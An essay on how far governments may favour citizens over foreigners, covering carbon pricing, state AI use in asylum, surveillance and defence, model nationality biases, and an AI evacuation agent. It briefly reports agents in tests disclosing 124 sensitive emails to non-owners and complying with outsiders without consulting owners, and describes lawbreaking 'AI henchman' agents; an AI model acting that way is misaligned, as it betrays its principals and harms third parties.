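A state that keeps its money or its vaccines withholds help, but a state that lets its industries emit carbon dioxide allows them to harm people. The United States has used a figure called the social cost of carbon to put a price on this harm. It is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, which officials compared with what a proposed climate rule would cost industry. They had to decide whether to include damage abroad. If k applied to harm as well, the figure would be

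(damage at home) + (damage abroad) / k.

Suppose a ton does $5 of damage in the United States and $45 elsewhere. An impartial government would use $50, a government with a k of 10 would use $9.50, and one that ignored foreigners would use $5.

American administrations have switched between these positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* explains that guidance from 2003, known as Circular A-4, told agencies to focus on domestic effects. According to the National Law Review, the Obama administration departed from this because carbon dioxide affects the whole world. The first Trump administration went back to counting domestic damage, and the Biden administration reversed that. The dollar figures below come from the journalist Lisa Friedman and from Policy Interns' *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025).

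| Administration | Scope of the damage | Estimate per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Worldwide | About $42 |
| Trump, first term | United States | $3 to $5 |
| Biden | Worldwide | $51, later $190 |
| Trump, second term | United States, unless the law requires more | No official figure |

Part of the drop from $42 to less than $5 came from giving less weight to the future, because the first Trump administration also raised the discount rate. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $5.20 today at a rate of 3%, but only 12 cents at 7%. The higher rate affected later generations of Americans as well as foreigners, so the drop doesn't measure the value of foreigners' welfare. The Biden administration was already counting foreigners when the figure was $51, so the rise to $190 had other causes.

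Using the worldwide figure doesn't prove that a government is impartial either. In a world of 10 similar countries, for example, each ton emitted anywhere might do $5 of damage to every country. If each government counts only the damage to its own country, they all treat a $50 harm as a $5 one, and all end up worse off. A government that cared only about its own citizens might therefore use the $50 figure if the other nine did so in return.

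In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop using the metric almost entirely. Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House's regulatory office, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that agencies would need to put a price on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where the law required them to analyze emissions, they should consider only domestic effects unless it also required them to look abroad. Clark argued that the estimates were too uncertain and would mislead the public when set beside firmer costs. He listed doubts about future growth, technology, discount rates and whether human emissions were changing the climate.

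Counting only domestic effects openly favors Americans, but refusing to put a price on emissions does not, because it leaves out damage to Americans as well as to everyone else. No value of k therefore describes that refusal. Uncertainty also seems a better reason to publish a range than to publish nothing, because an agency that adds up costs and benefits without any figure for climate damage has in effect counted that damage as zero.

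The Environmental Protection Agency went further in February 2026, when it repealed the climate standards for vehicles and the scientific finding behind them. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set emission standards because of global climate change, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it has such authority (Pillion, *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report*, 2026). President Trump said the repeal would save Americans $1.3 trillion, but the administration's own analyses put the costs anywhere from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs*, 2026).

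### Harming and failing to help

If Americans had to pay $30 to avoid emitting the earlier ton, which does $5 of damage at home and $45 abroad, they would lose $25 on balance and foreigners would gain $45. A government should require the payment if 45 / k is at least 25, so one with a k above 1.8 would let the emission go ahead. The arithmetic resembles that of aid, but refusing aid leaves foreigners as poor as they were, while allowing the emission makes them $45 poorer so that Americans can be $25 better off.

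Even strong defenders of national partiality distinguish harming foreigners from failing to help them. Draper (2018), in *Responsibility and Climate-induced Displacement*, explains that Miller holds duties not to harm to be stricter than duties to help, other things being equal. Miller also allows no extra weight for citizens when basic rights are violated, so if emissions violate those rights, a government that follows him can't count only domestic damage.

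Miller himself approaches climate change differently. *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller 2008), a pair of lectures he gave in Beijing, presents cutting emissions as a joint project that countries must carry out on fair terms. Draper reports that Miller would ask nothing of societies where poverty is endemic and would divide the cost equally per person among the better-off societies. If two rich countries with 50 million and 200 million people had to bear $25 billion, each person's share would be $100, so the smaller country would pay $5 billion and the larger one $20 billion. A country that refused its share would treat its partners unfairly, whether or not its emissions had harmed anyone.

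Miller doesn't hold countries responsible for emissions before about the mid-1980s. He argues that those emissions were not harmful in themselves, because the harm comes from the combined effect of all emissions. This argument seems to excuse current emissions too, since a ton emitted today also does its damage mostly in combination with others. His general test of responsibility gives a better reason for a cut-off, because it holds agents responsible only for consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen. That excuses a factory owner in 1880 but not a government in 2026. Draper argues that Miller should therefore accept some strong duties toward people whom climate change drives from their homes, and that in some cases a state could owe them asylum as compensation.

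Goodin's theory doesn't support a domestic-only figure either, because it only assigns responsibility for helping people. Abizadeh and Gilabert's account of special duties also doesn't support one.

This does not require a state to stop all emissions, which would rule out most car journeys. Counting foreign damage in full (k = 1) is more practical, but it may still be too lenient. If emitting a ton earns Americans $60 and does $50 of damage worldwide, this standard allows it because the gains exceed the losses. Foreigners still bear $45 of the damage and receive nothing, and a strict duty not to harm them would probably require the Americans to pay them for it.

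## How governments' AI systems treat foreigners

Governments now use AI systems on foreigners in many ways that don't require deciding whether harm to foreigners counts. An asylum office can use software to shorten interview transcripts without making that decision, whereas an agency that puts a price on carbon emissions has to decide whether to count damage abroad. The asylum software can still affect the outcome if its summary leaves out the detail that would have won someone's case. Officials nearly always say that a human decides each case, so the system's effect depends largely on how far it determines what that person sees.

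### Asylum, visas and borders

Britain's Home Office piloted two asylum tools in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which may run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarizes official information about conditions in the applicant's country. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), neither tool can replace any part of the decision. Caseworkers decide whether to grant asylum, using information that the tools have selected and worded.

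On average, caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Sample checks found decisions of similar quality with and without the tools. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot tested only decisions made with vetted summaries. It was also too small to compare outcomes for every group of applicants. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but worse performance for a less common one could easily have gone undetected.

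Both tools are now in regular use. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. He mentioned regular checks on interviews and decisions, but no specialist who vets each summary first. The reading rule is also slightly at odds with the time savings, because a summary may help someone read 50 pages faster but also gives a caseworker with a long backlog a reason to skim them.

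Lawyers have objected to the tools on similar grounds. In a legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN, they argue that the tools generate new text instead of indexing the evidence, and so filter what the caseworker considers. A summary can leave out something on page 31 of the transcript that an index would have led her to. The summaries in the pilot did not include references to the transcript.

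The US Department of Homeland Security uses AI much more widely, with 238 uses in its 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Of these, 86 were in law enforcement, mostly at the border agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). FedScoop reported in January 2026 that ICE's recent additions included systems that process tips, review mobile phone data and confirm people's identities from biometric data.

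The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a tool that searches visa applicants' records and uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and a system that translates during immigration interviews. It also reports that ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their cases were pending.

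The score came closest to a judgment about a person. A score of five did not by itself put anyone in detention, but an officer who gave someone with that score light supervision and then lost track of him would have had to justify that choice. Translation influences decisions less visibly, because an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot tell whether the system has left out a "not".

### Intelligence, diplomacy and war

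Governments publish much less about these uses. Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that American defense and intelligence agencies used its model Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He did not say how closely analysts checked its work. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes wrote in *The Situation* (2026) that the military did not use fully autonomous weapons. A person therefore still approves an attack, though a model may have sorted the intelligence behind it.

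| Use | What the system does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| British asylum tools | Summarize interviews and country information | Whether to grant asylum |
| US visa records search | Finds records and flags possible fraud | How to resolve the screening |
| ICE translation | Translates during interviews | What to ask, and what follows from the answers |
| ICE Hurricane Score (retired) | Rated the risk that someone would disappear | How closely to supervise that person |
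| US State Department chatbot | Drafts, translates and summarizes text | What to send or recommend |
| Claude in US defense agencies | Helps with intelligence analysis and planning | Which operations to carry out |

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two limits. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion:

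- In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

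Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said current models were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better technology would remove. He also said such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and he offered to help with the research. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he thought it incompatible with democratic values, and better technology would make that objection more pressing.

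The department wanted to use AI for essentially anything the law allowed. The law lets American agencies buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can assemble these into a detailed picture of someone's life. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own agreement with the department. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* reported at the time that this deal did not explicitly prohibit using such purchased data either.

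President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued on March 9. The department had relied on two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached different results.

In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic and issued a permanent injunction. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the designation under the first statute was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy.

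On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. They also cited Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

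If a model's refusals can make it a supply chain risk, as the majority reasoned, a developer that trained its model to refuse tasks that would seriously wrong people abroad might lose its defense contracts.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the broader designation.

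### Surveillance of everyone else

Anthropic's limit on surveillance does not protect foreigners abroad. Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and some people outside the United States took this to mean that mass surveillance was acceptable if they were the targets.

Defenders of the limit reply that a government has far more power over its own citizens than over foreigners. It can arrest, prosecute and tax its citizens, and use surveillance against those organizing to vote it out. A Norwegian whose emails the National Security Agency reads may never notice any effect. Critics answer that the United States also exercises power abroad, through wars and drone strikes, and that it can pass information to friendly governments that persecute dissidents. During the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, for example, American officials gave the army lists of communists.

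The reply gives a good reason for a strict limit at home, but it doesn't show that no limit is needed abroad. It also resembles Blake's and Nagel's arguments from coercion, and like them it doesn't single out citizens. Suppose the Filipino nurse works in Ohio on a temporary visa and the emigrant in Australia is an American. The US government has much more power over the nurse. Whether the limit covers her depends on whether it applies to surveillance of "Americans", as in Anthropic's legal complaint, or to "domestic" surveillance, as Amodei put it.

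| Person | "Surveillance of Americans" | "Domestic surveillance" | Possible target under Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Covered | Covered | No |
| American in Australia | Covered | Unclear | No |
| Filipino nurse in Ohio | Probably not covered | Covered | No |
| Norwegian in Oslo | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

"Mass surveillance" is also unclear. Wittes, who supports Anthropic's lawsuit, notes that the term has no specific legal meaning in American law. Cameras that compare the face of everyone at the Pentagon's door with pictures of known terrorists are a legal kind of mass surveillance. He suggests that the company limit its ban to covert collection of bulk data on large numbers of Americans without a warrant or other legal process, and allow Claude to analyze data that the government already has. This ban would be clearer, but it would permit much of what worried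 Amodei, because the new danger comes largely from analyzing the data.

### What American law says about foreigners

The last column of the table refers to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect, without a warrant for each target, the communications of foreigners they believe to be outside the United States. The agencies may not use it to target "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents, or anyone they believe to be in the country. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that they use it on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. Executive Order 12333, which governs other intelligence collection, also restricts spying on Americans, but under different rules.

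This reverses the pattern Goodin found in the law of property and pollution, which protected foreigners better than citizens. The reason may be that a government will complain if a neighboring state's dam or factory harms its territory, whereas most governments spy on foreigners themselves and so have less interest in forbidding it.

Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under existing court orders until March 17, 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House of Representatives voted 235–191 in April to extend Section 702 to 2029, but the Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking up the bill. By November, senior officials were pressing Congress to renew Section 702 before a new Democratic majority took over in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*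 (2026) explains that the new majority would probably demand stronger warrant requirements for searches for information about Americans.

Members of Congress argue almost entirely about Americans whose messages agencies collect incidentally. The House bill would have required monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for information about US persons and set criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Neither measure would help the Norwegian. An order that President Biden signed in 2022 gives her some protection, because it required signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate whatever a person's nationality. But a later president can withdraw an order much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

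A separate set of rules covers AI in civilian agencies. The White House budget office calls a use "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and provide a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not comply by April 3, 2026.

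The definition depends on a decision's effect, not the nationality of the person affected, so in principle it protects visa applicants as well as citizens. But an agency can avoid the requirements by concluding that a system is not a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop reports that Homeland Security did this with its visa records search, calling it an advanced search function. The law and policy site Just Security criticized a similar move in an earlier inventory, where the department classed some tools as lower-risk because a human reviewed the output. People tend to defer to automated results, so human review may add less protection than the department assumed. The rules do not cover national security systems.

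### Europe's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act has a category for this subject. The European Commission notes that people in migration and asylum procedures are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide, and it lists four high-risk uses:

1. polygraphs and similar tools
2. assessing the risk that a person poses on entering a member state, including risks to security or health and the risk of irregular migration
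3. helping to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits
4. detecting, recognizing or identifying people, apart from checking travel documents

The Act permits these uses where other laws allow them, but requires safeguards such as risk management, adequate data and human oversight. *Recital 60* adds that states may not use AI to evade the Refugee Convention or to violate the ban on returning people to places where they would face persecution.

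Most of the people these rules protect are foreigners, since few citizens seek asylum in their own country, and the protection does not depend on having European citizenship. The rules were due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but have been delayed until December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

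The Act has a gap like the American one. A developer may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. If an EU country adopted a tool like Britain's interview summarizer, people would probably argue over whether summarizing the evidence is merely preparatory. The Act also excludes systems that states use only for military, defense or national security purposes.

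### How models weigh nationalities

A model may also treat people differently by nationality without anyone having intended it. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure this in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500 and asked which the model preferred. From the choices they estimated a utility μ for each outcome and a noise term σ, so that

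probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's utility is 1, B's is 0 and both noise terms are 0.5, the model should choose A about 92% of the time.

Larger models chose more consistently, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. They also calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. Their best-known result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. OpenAI, an American company, is unlikely to have chosen this ranking.

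These results held when the researchers reworded or translated the questions. But Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that nobody had tested whether they held when a model was doing a different task. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same kinds of choices both in a neutral form and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

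The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96, since models nearly always rank a cure for Alzheimer's above a nuclear war. Finer judgments varied more, with about 61% of the 50 outcomes changing rank significantly between at least two contexts. Human life was among the less stable subjects. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

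That last figure is the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest, so it can never be below 1, and random error alone will usually push it higher. It also depends on where zero is set. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, the ratio is 2, but setting zero one unit lower makes the utilities 3 and 2 and the ratio 1.5. Trhlik and colleagues put zero at "no change", which is a sensible choice but not the only one. The ratio equals the number of lives a model would trade for one only if the model values two lives exactly twice as much as one.

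Earlier researchers had asked GPT-4o-mini millions of questions comparing places and found that it favored the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes", more beautiful people or a higher life expectancy. Changing the context significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. For the one model on which they ran all the checks, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only paraphrased the question. On the subjective questions, the French, Chinese and Anthropic models leaned toward the Global South. All five models moved toward the North when the question had no context, which is how most earlier studies had asked it.

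These answers do not establish a compatriot weight, k. A model's answer that Peru has better vibes than Switzerland does not show that it values a Peruvian's life more. None of the contexts involved government work. But if whose life a model favors changes between an essay and a Reddit post, a test under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how it would behave in a visa office.

### Learned bias and official priority

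A bias that a model picks up from its training data differs from a priority that a government has set, even when both favor the same people. Nobody voted for the bias, officials may not know about it, and it can change with the wording of a task. It can also work against the government's own citizens, as GPT-4o's ranking of American lives would if an American agency relied on it.

Much of the bias that matters in immigration favors some foreigners over others. Even if a government values its citizens' interests 1,000 times as much as foreigners', that gives it no reason to treat a Kenyan applicant worse than a Swiss one, since neither is its citizen. It may have other reasons, such as a visa treaty with Switzerland, but it can state those explicitly.

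An agency could separate the effect of its written rules from unauthorized bias by giving a system files that are identical except for nationality. Suppose the system recommends extra checks for 30% of the Kenyan files and 10% of the Swiss ones, and the written rules account for 5 percentage points of the difference. The other 15 points are bias that no one authorized. The 5 points reflect government policy, and retraining the model would not settle whether that policy is justified.

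### What the developers' documents say

Developers also shape how a model treats people who are not using it. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that Claude acts on behalf of its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of everyone else. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests. This would apply to a foreign trade delegation facing an American negotiator who used Claude.

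OpenAI's Model Spec relies more than Anthropic's constitution on ranking instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules at the top. In the versions from late 2025, those rules say that OpenAI's models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and they do not limit this to Americans. The surveillance rule is therefore broader than the limit Anthropic defended against the Pentagon. Anthropic's constitution says more about how to treat outsiders in less extreme cases. Neither document gives people more or less weight because of their nationality.

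It is hard to know how much this protects foreigners in practice. Wittes points out that Section 702 is not technically mass surveillance, because agencies choose each target individually, however many there are. A government could therefore accept OpenAI's rule and keep collecting the communications of hundreds of thousands of people. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company has said that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also builds custom models for national security customers, so the constitution may not describe the model used to read a foreigner's intercepted messages.

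## Which account should govern an AI agent acting for a government

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with limited human direction. Suppose a government uses one to fill an evacuation flight from a city under siege. The plane has 100 seats, but 120 people are waiting at the airport, 80 of them the government's citizens and 40 of them stateless. The citizens could instead leave safely on a ship that will collect them in two days. The ship's captain accepts only passport holders, so the stateless people can leave only by plane.

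### A hundred seats for 120 people

If the agent boards citizens first, 80 citizens and 20 stateless people fly out, and the other 20 stateless people have no way out. If it boards the stateless people first, all 40 of them fly out with 60 citizens, the remaining 20 citizens take the ship, and everyone escapes.

The two plans differ only in who gets 20 of the seats. Suppose a citizen who waits for the ship has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, roughly the risk of a year on American roads, and a stateless person who stays behind has a 1 in 2 chance. Giving the 20 seats to stateless people leads to 0.002 expected deaths, and giving them to citizens leads to 10. The agent should put citizens in those seats only if the compatriot weight, k, is at least 5,000.

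Miller could hardly accept such a weight. Even if the rescue falls under his comparatively weak duty to help people whom other states have failed, social justice at home doesn't require sparing 20 citizens a two-day wait. The wait also seems to pass his test of a reasonable burden, since people accept about the same small risk when they drive.

Goodin reaches the same allocation for a different reason. The citizens have a government looking after them, but the stateless people have none, so they are the residual responsibility of all states. That duty normally falls on no state in particular. Here it falls on the only state with a plane at the airport, just as the duty to help a swimmer in trouble falls on the only person on the beach.

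On the trustee account, officials manage the public's money on terms they did not set. If the terms are to bring citizens home, all 80 citizens board first. The agent may presumably offer the 20 spare seats to other people, since no citizen loses by it. A trustee could go further if the citizens themselves owed strangers an easy rescue, because she would be fulfilling their duty on their behalf. But we would need a separate theory of what citizens owe to know whether they had that duty.

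### If the ship can't come

Now suppose fighting closes the port. Anyone who misses the plane has a 1 in 2 chance of dying, citizen or not. Whoever gets the seats, 20 people stay behind, so the expected number of deaths is 10.

Any k above 1 now puts every citizen ahead of every stateless person. A k of 1.01 produces the same passenger list as a k of 1,000, so a government that gives its agent a mild preference for citizens would get absolute priority for them. The agent could instead give a mild preference a mild effect by holding a weighted lottery. In an equal lottery, each person has an 83% chance of a seat, and on average about 67 citizens and 33 stateless people fly. If the lottery is weighted to give each citizen a 90% chance, each stateless person has a 70% chance, and on average 72 citizens and 28 stateless people fly.

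Miller could accept either strict priority or a weighted lottery, because he allows extra weight for citizens without explaining how to apply it to seats on a plane. It is harder to say what Goodin should recommend, but an equal lottery fits his theory better than favoring the citizens. He derives the government's responsibility for its citizens from the same general duty that it owes to the stateless people, and nothing in his theory makes a citizen's life count for more. Still, the government is responsible for its citizens, and one might expect a doctor with a single free bed to give it to a patient on her own list. Goodin could also favor the citizens if that protected more people in the long run, perhaps because nurses would work in dangerous places only if they knew their government would fetch them, but he would need evidence for this.

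| Account | Ship available | No ship |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | 60 citizens, 40 stateless people | 80 citizens and 20 stateless people, or a weighted lottery |
| Goodin | 60 citizens, 40 stateless people | Equal lottery, with about 67 citizens and 33 stateless people |
| Trustee told to bring citizens home | 80 citizens, 20 stateless people | 80 citizens, 20 stateless people |

The trustee's list is the same whether or not the citizens need the plane. An agent governed by this account alone would therefore leave 20 people in mortal danger to spare 20 citizens a short wait, which is a serious defect in the account.

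### Acting on ties one does not share

An AI agent can favor a government's citizens even though it is nobody's compatriot. An executor need not love a dead man's daughter to give her his savings. British embassies employ many local staff who are not British but who put British travelers first when that is their job. In each case, the reason for the partiality belongs to the principal, the person or body the agent acts for.

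In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) argues that states can be moral agents but that current AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them. She defines a moral agent as one that can evaluate its reasons for an action and act on that evaluation. She warns against "misplaced responsibility", which occurs when people treat machines as if they already met this standard. If she is right, a current AI agent acquires no duty of its own. The state keeps its duties to citizens and discharges them through the agent, so leaving 20 people behind is the government's act.

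AI systems have become much more capable since Erskine wrote, and she says people should reassess the question as the technology develops. But even a system that qualified as a moral agent would have no ties of its own to these citizens, so it would be in the same position as the executor.

A principal's permission to favor someone also doesn't remove the agent's other obligations. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes the legal scholars who developed the idea of law-following AI. They explain that, under the law of agency, agents were assumed to keep an independent obligation to obey the law, partly so that principals could not profit by shifting harm onto outsiders. The executor may give the daughter her father's money, but he may not rob a neighbor for her, even if the father would have done so. Similarly, an evacuation agent can adopt a government's reasons for helping its citizens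 without gaining permission to harm foreigners.

Human agents have personal reasons to respect such limits, but an AI system has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They also doubt that present systems can meet the duties American law imposes on agents, including loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They describe tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner made a request sound urgent. In another case, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request but complied without doing so.

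At an airport under siege, every request is urgent. A frightened man might get a seat because he happened to phrase his message well, even though the minister never meant him to have one and no theory of partiality would justify giving it to him.

### Choosing to use a prerogative

Suppose the minister says only "Fill the plane." If the state has a duty to favor its citizens, the agent can reasonably infer that citizens have some priority, though not how much. But if the state has only a prerogative, somebody has to decide to use it, and the minister has not.

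Even if a solicitor is sure that a client who died without a will wanted his niece to have everything, the solicitor can't distribute the estate that way, because the law of intestacy determines who inherits. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises a similar question about a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction may have implicit limits, and it is unclear when the agent should ask the user for consent. Applied to the evacuation, this business example suggests that an agent told to fill the plane has no authority to leave 20 people in a war zone for other passengers' convenience.

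The agent can't claim Scheffler's prerogative for itself either, because the citizens, not the agent, bear the burden of waiting.

So the agent should ask the ministry about the 20 seats on which the two boarding plans differ. Both plans include at least 60 citizens and 20 stateless people, so the agent can fill those 80 seats immediately, starting with the citizens least able to wait.

If no answer arrives before takeoff, the 20 stateless people should probably have the seats, since nobody entitled to put the citizens first has chosen to. A defender of the trustee account would object that the agent has no permission to give away public property. But it also has no permission to use the seats to spare citizens a wait, and wrongly doing that would be much worse. Ministers could avoid the problem by instructing the agent beforehand, for instance to board citizens first unless this leaves other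 people with no way out.

### People on no list

An agent told to evacuate citizens would probably start from the embassy's register. It would find 80 names, assign 80 seats and report that it had finished, with 20 seats empty. It would leave out the stateless people because it never considered them, not because it judged them less important.

On Goodin's theory, a state may favor its own citizens on the presumption that everyone else has a protector, so checking whether that is true is part of its agent's job. An agent that works only from lists fails at that job because it will miss people who are on none of them, just as doctors in Goodin's hospital analogy would miss an unassigned patient if they saw only the patients on their lists.

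The agent would need to check more than passports. Suppose 10 other people at the airport have valid passports from the state that is shelling the city but are fleeing its secret police. A database would show that they have a government. The agent also needs to know whether that government will protect them, which may require interviewing them or reading recent reports about the country.

A prerogative to favor citizens doesn't by itself require the government to look for anyone else. Miller's theory gives it a reason to look, because he recognizes some duties to outsiders whom others have failed. But the citizens' priority doesn't depend on what the government finds, so an agent designed around his theory could board citizens before it found out who else was there.

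### One system that can read every file

Goodin's 1988 article does not discuss AI, so any application of his argument to AI is an inference. One of his reasons for assigning responsibility was that nobody can absorb the details of a great many cases at once. If one AI system can read the files of every patient in a hospital, this is a weaker reason to divide the patients among doctors, and also a weaker reason to divide the world's population among governments.

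AI could also make some coordination unnecessary. A crowded beach might not need a lifeguard if a system tracked every swimmer and sent the closest and most capable bather to help anyone in trouble. In principle, a system could similarly match people in danger to the states best placed to help them, without assigning each person one protector at birth.

The information argument would still partly hold, because a system can assess only the information it has. The gap between what a state knows about its own people and about others would narrow but not close. The citizens at the airport may have years of medical and tax records, whereas some of the stateless people may never have appeared in an official file. Governments also have good reasons not to give a foreign system their citizens' medical histories.

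Accountability gives a stronger reason to keep particular states in charge. If a worldwide system assigned helpers case by case and left someone out, each government could blame the system. Erskine's argument implies that blaming the system would be a mistake, since on her view the machine bears no duty. If helpers are assigned in advance, a particular government has to explain what went wrong, and its citizens can vote it out. This does little for people whose government holds no real elections, or who have no government.

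Advocacy also remains important. A person accused of a crime needs a lawyer who is on his side, even if the prosecutor knows every detail of the case. A single system that represented both sides would have a conflict of interest, however well informed it was. According to Cheong and colleagues, American agency law lets an agent serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent.

AI may extend Goodin's scheme here more than replace it. Human advocates are expensive, which is one reason many refugees have none. A charity could give each of the 40 stateless people an AI agent to gather their documents and argue for their seat. This would only partly meet the condition that everyone has a competent protector, because the agent could not provide a plane or a country to take them to.

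### Rival governments with the same model

Two governments may well use the same AI model, each with its own instructions. This is more like hiring two lawyers from the same law school than sharing one lawyer, because each copy of the model can keep its client's secrets and argue its client's case. But both copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two governments each have a 10% chance of overlooking a particular stateless person. If their errors are independent, both will overlook him only 1% of the time. If the same flaw in the same model causes every error, both will overlook him 10% of the time. Residual responsibility depends on one state noticing the people another has missed, so it could weaken if governments come to rely on the same model.

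An applicant whom one country wrongly refuses can sometimes try another, but this helps him less if both use a model biased against applicants from his region.

A shared model doesn't guarantee coordination either. The two states in the earlier example, with 10 patients each, met 12 needs when each spent half its units abroad and chose patients at random. If both used the same model to rank patients by urgency and didn't consult each other, they would choose the same 10 people. The other 10 would get nothing, and at a success rate of 0.9 the two states would meet only 9 needs. If the agents could exchange lists, they could avoid the overlap and meet 15.

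Cheong and colleagues emphasize that a model's trainer shapes how an agent reasons, while its user can only instruct it from outside. If both governments in a negotiation used agents from the same developer, one change in training could therefore shift both sides at once, and the governments might not know why their agents had become more willing to compromise.

These points are inferences as well, and how much they matter depends on how similar the copies remain once governments have customized them.

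### Loyal agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) calls an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to its principal's instructions. This loyalty doesn't protect foreigners. The paper calls an agent that is only loyal an "AI henchman". Such an agent breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal overall. It would often obey the law, but only to avoid trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A government can usually expect less trouble for wronging foreigners who can't vote and would struggle to sue.

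Some proposals for loyal agents are mainly meant to protect users from companies. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes requiring developers and deployers of consumer agents to act in users' best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. It does not discuss governments. A similar rule for the evacuation agent would stop its developer from secretly saving seats for company staff, but it wouldn't help the stateless people.

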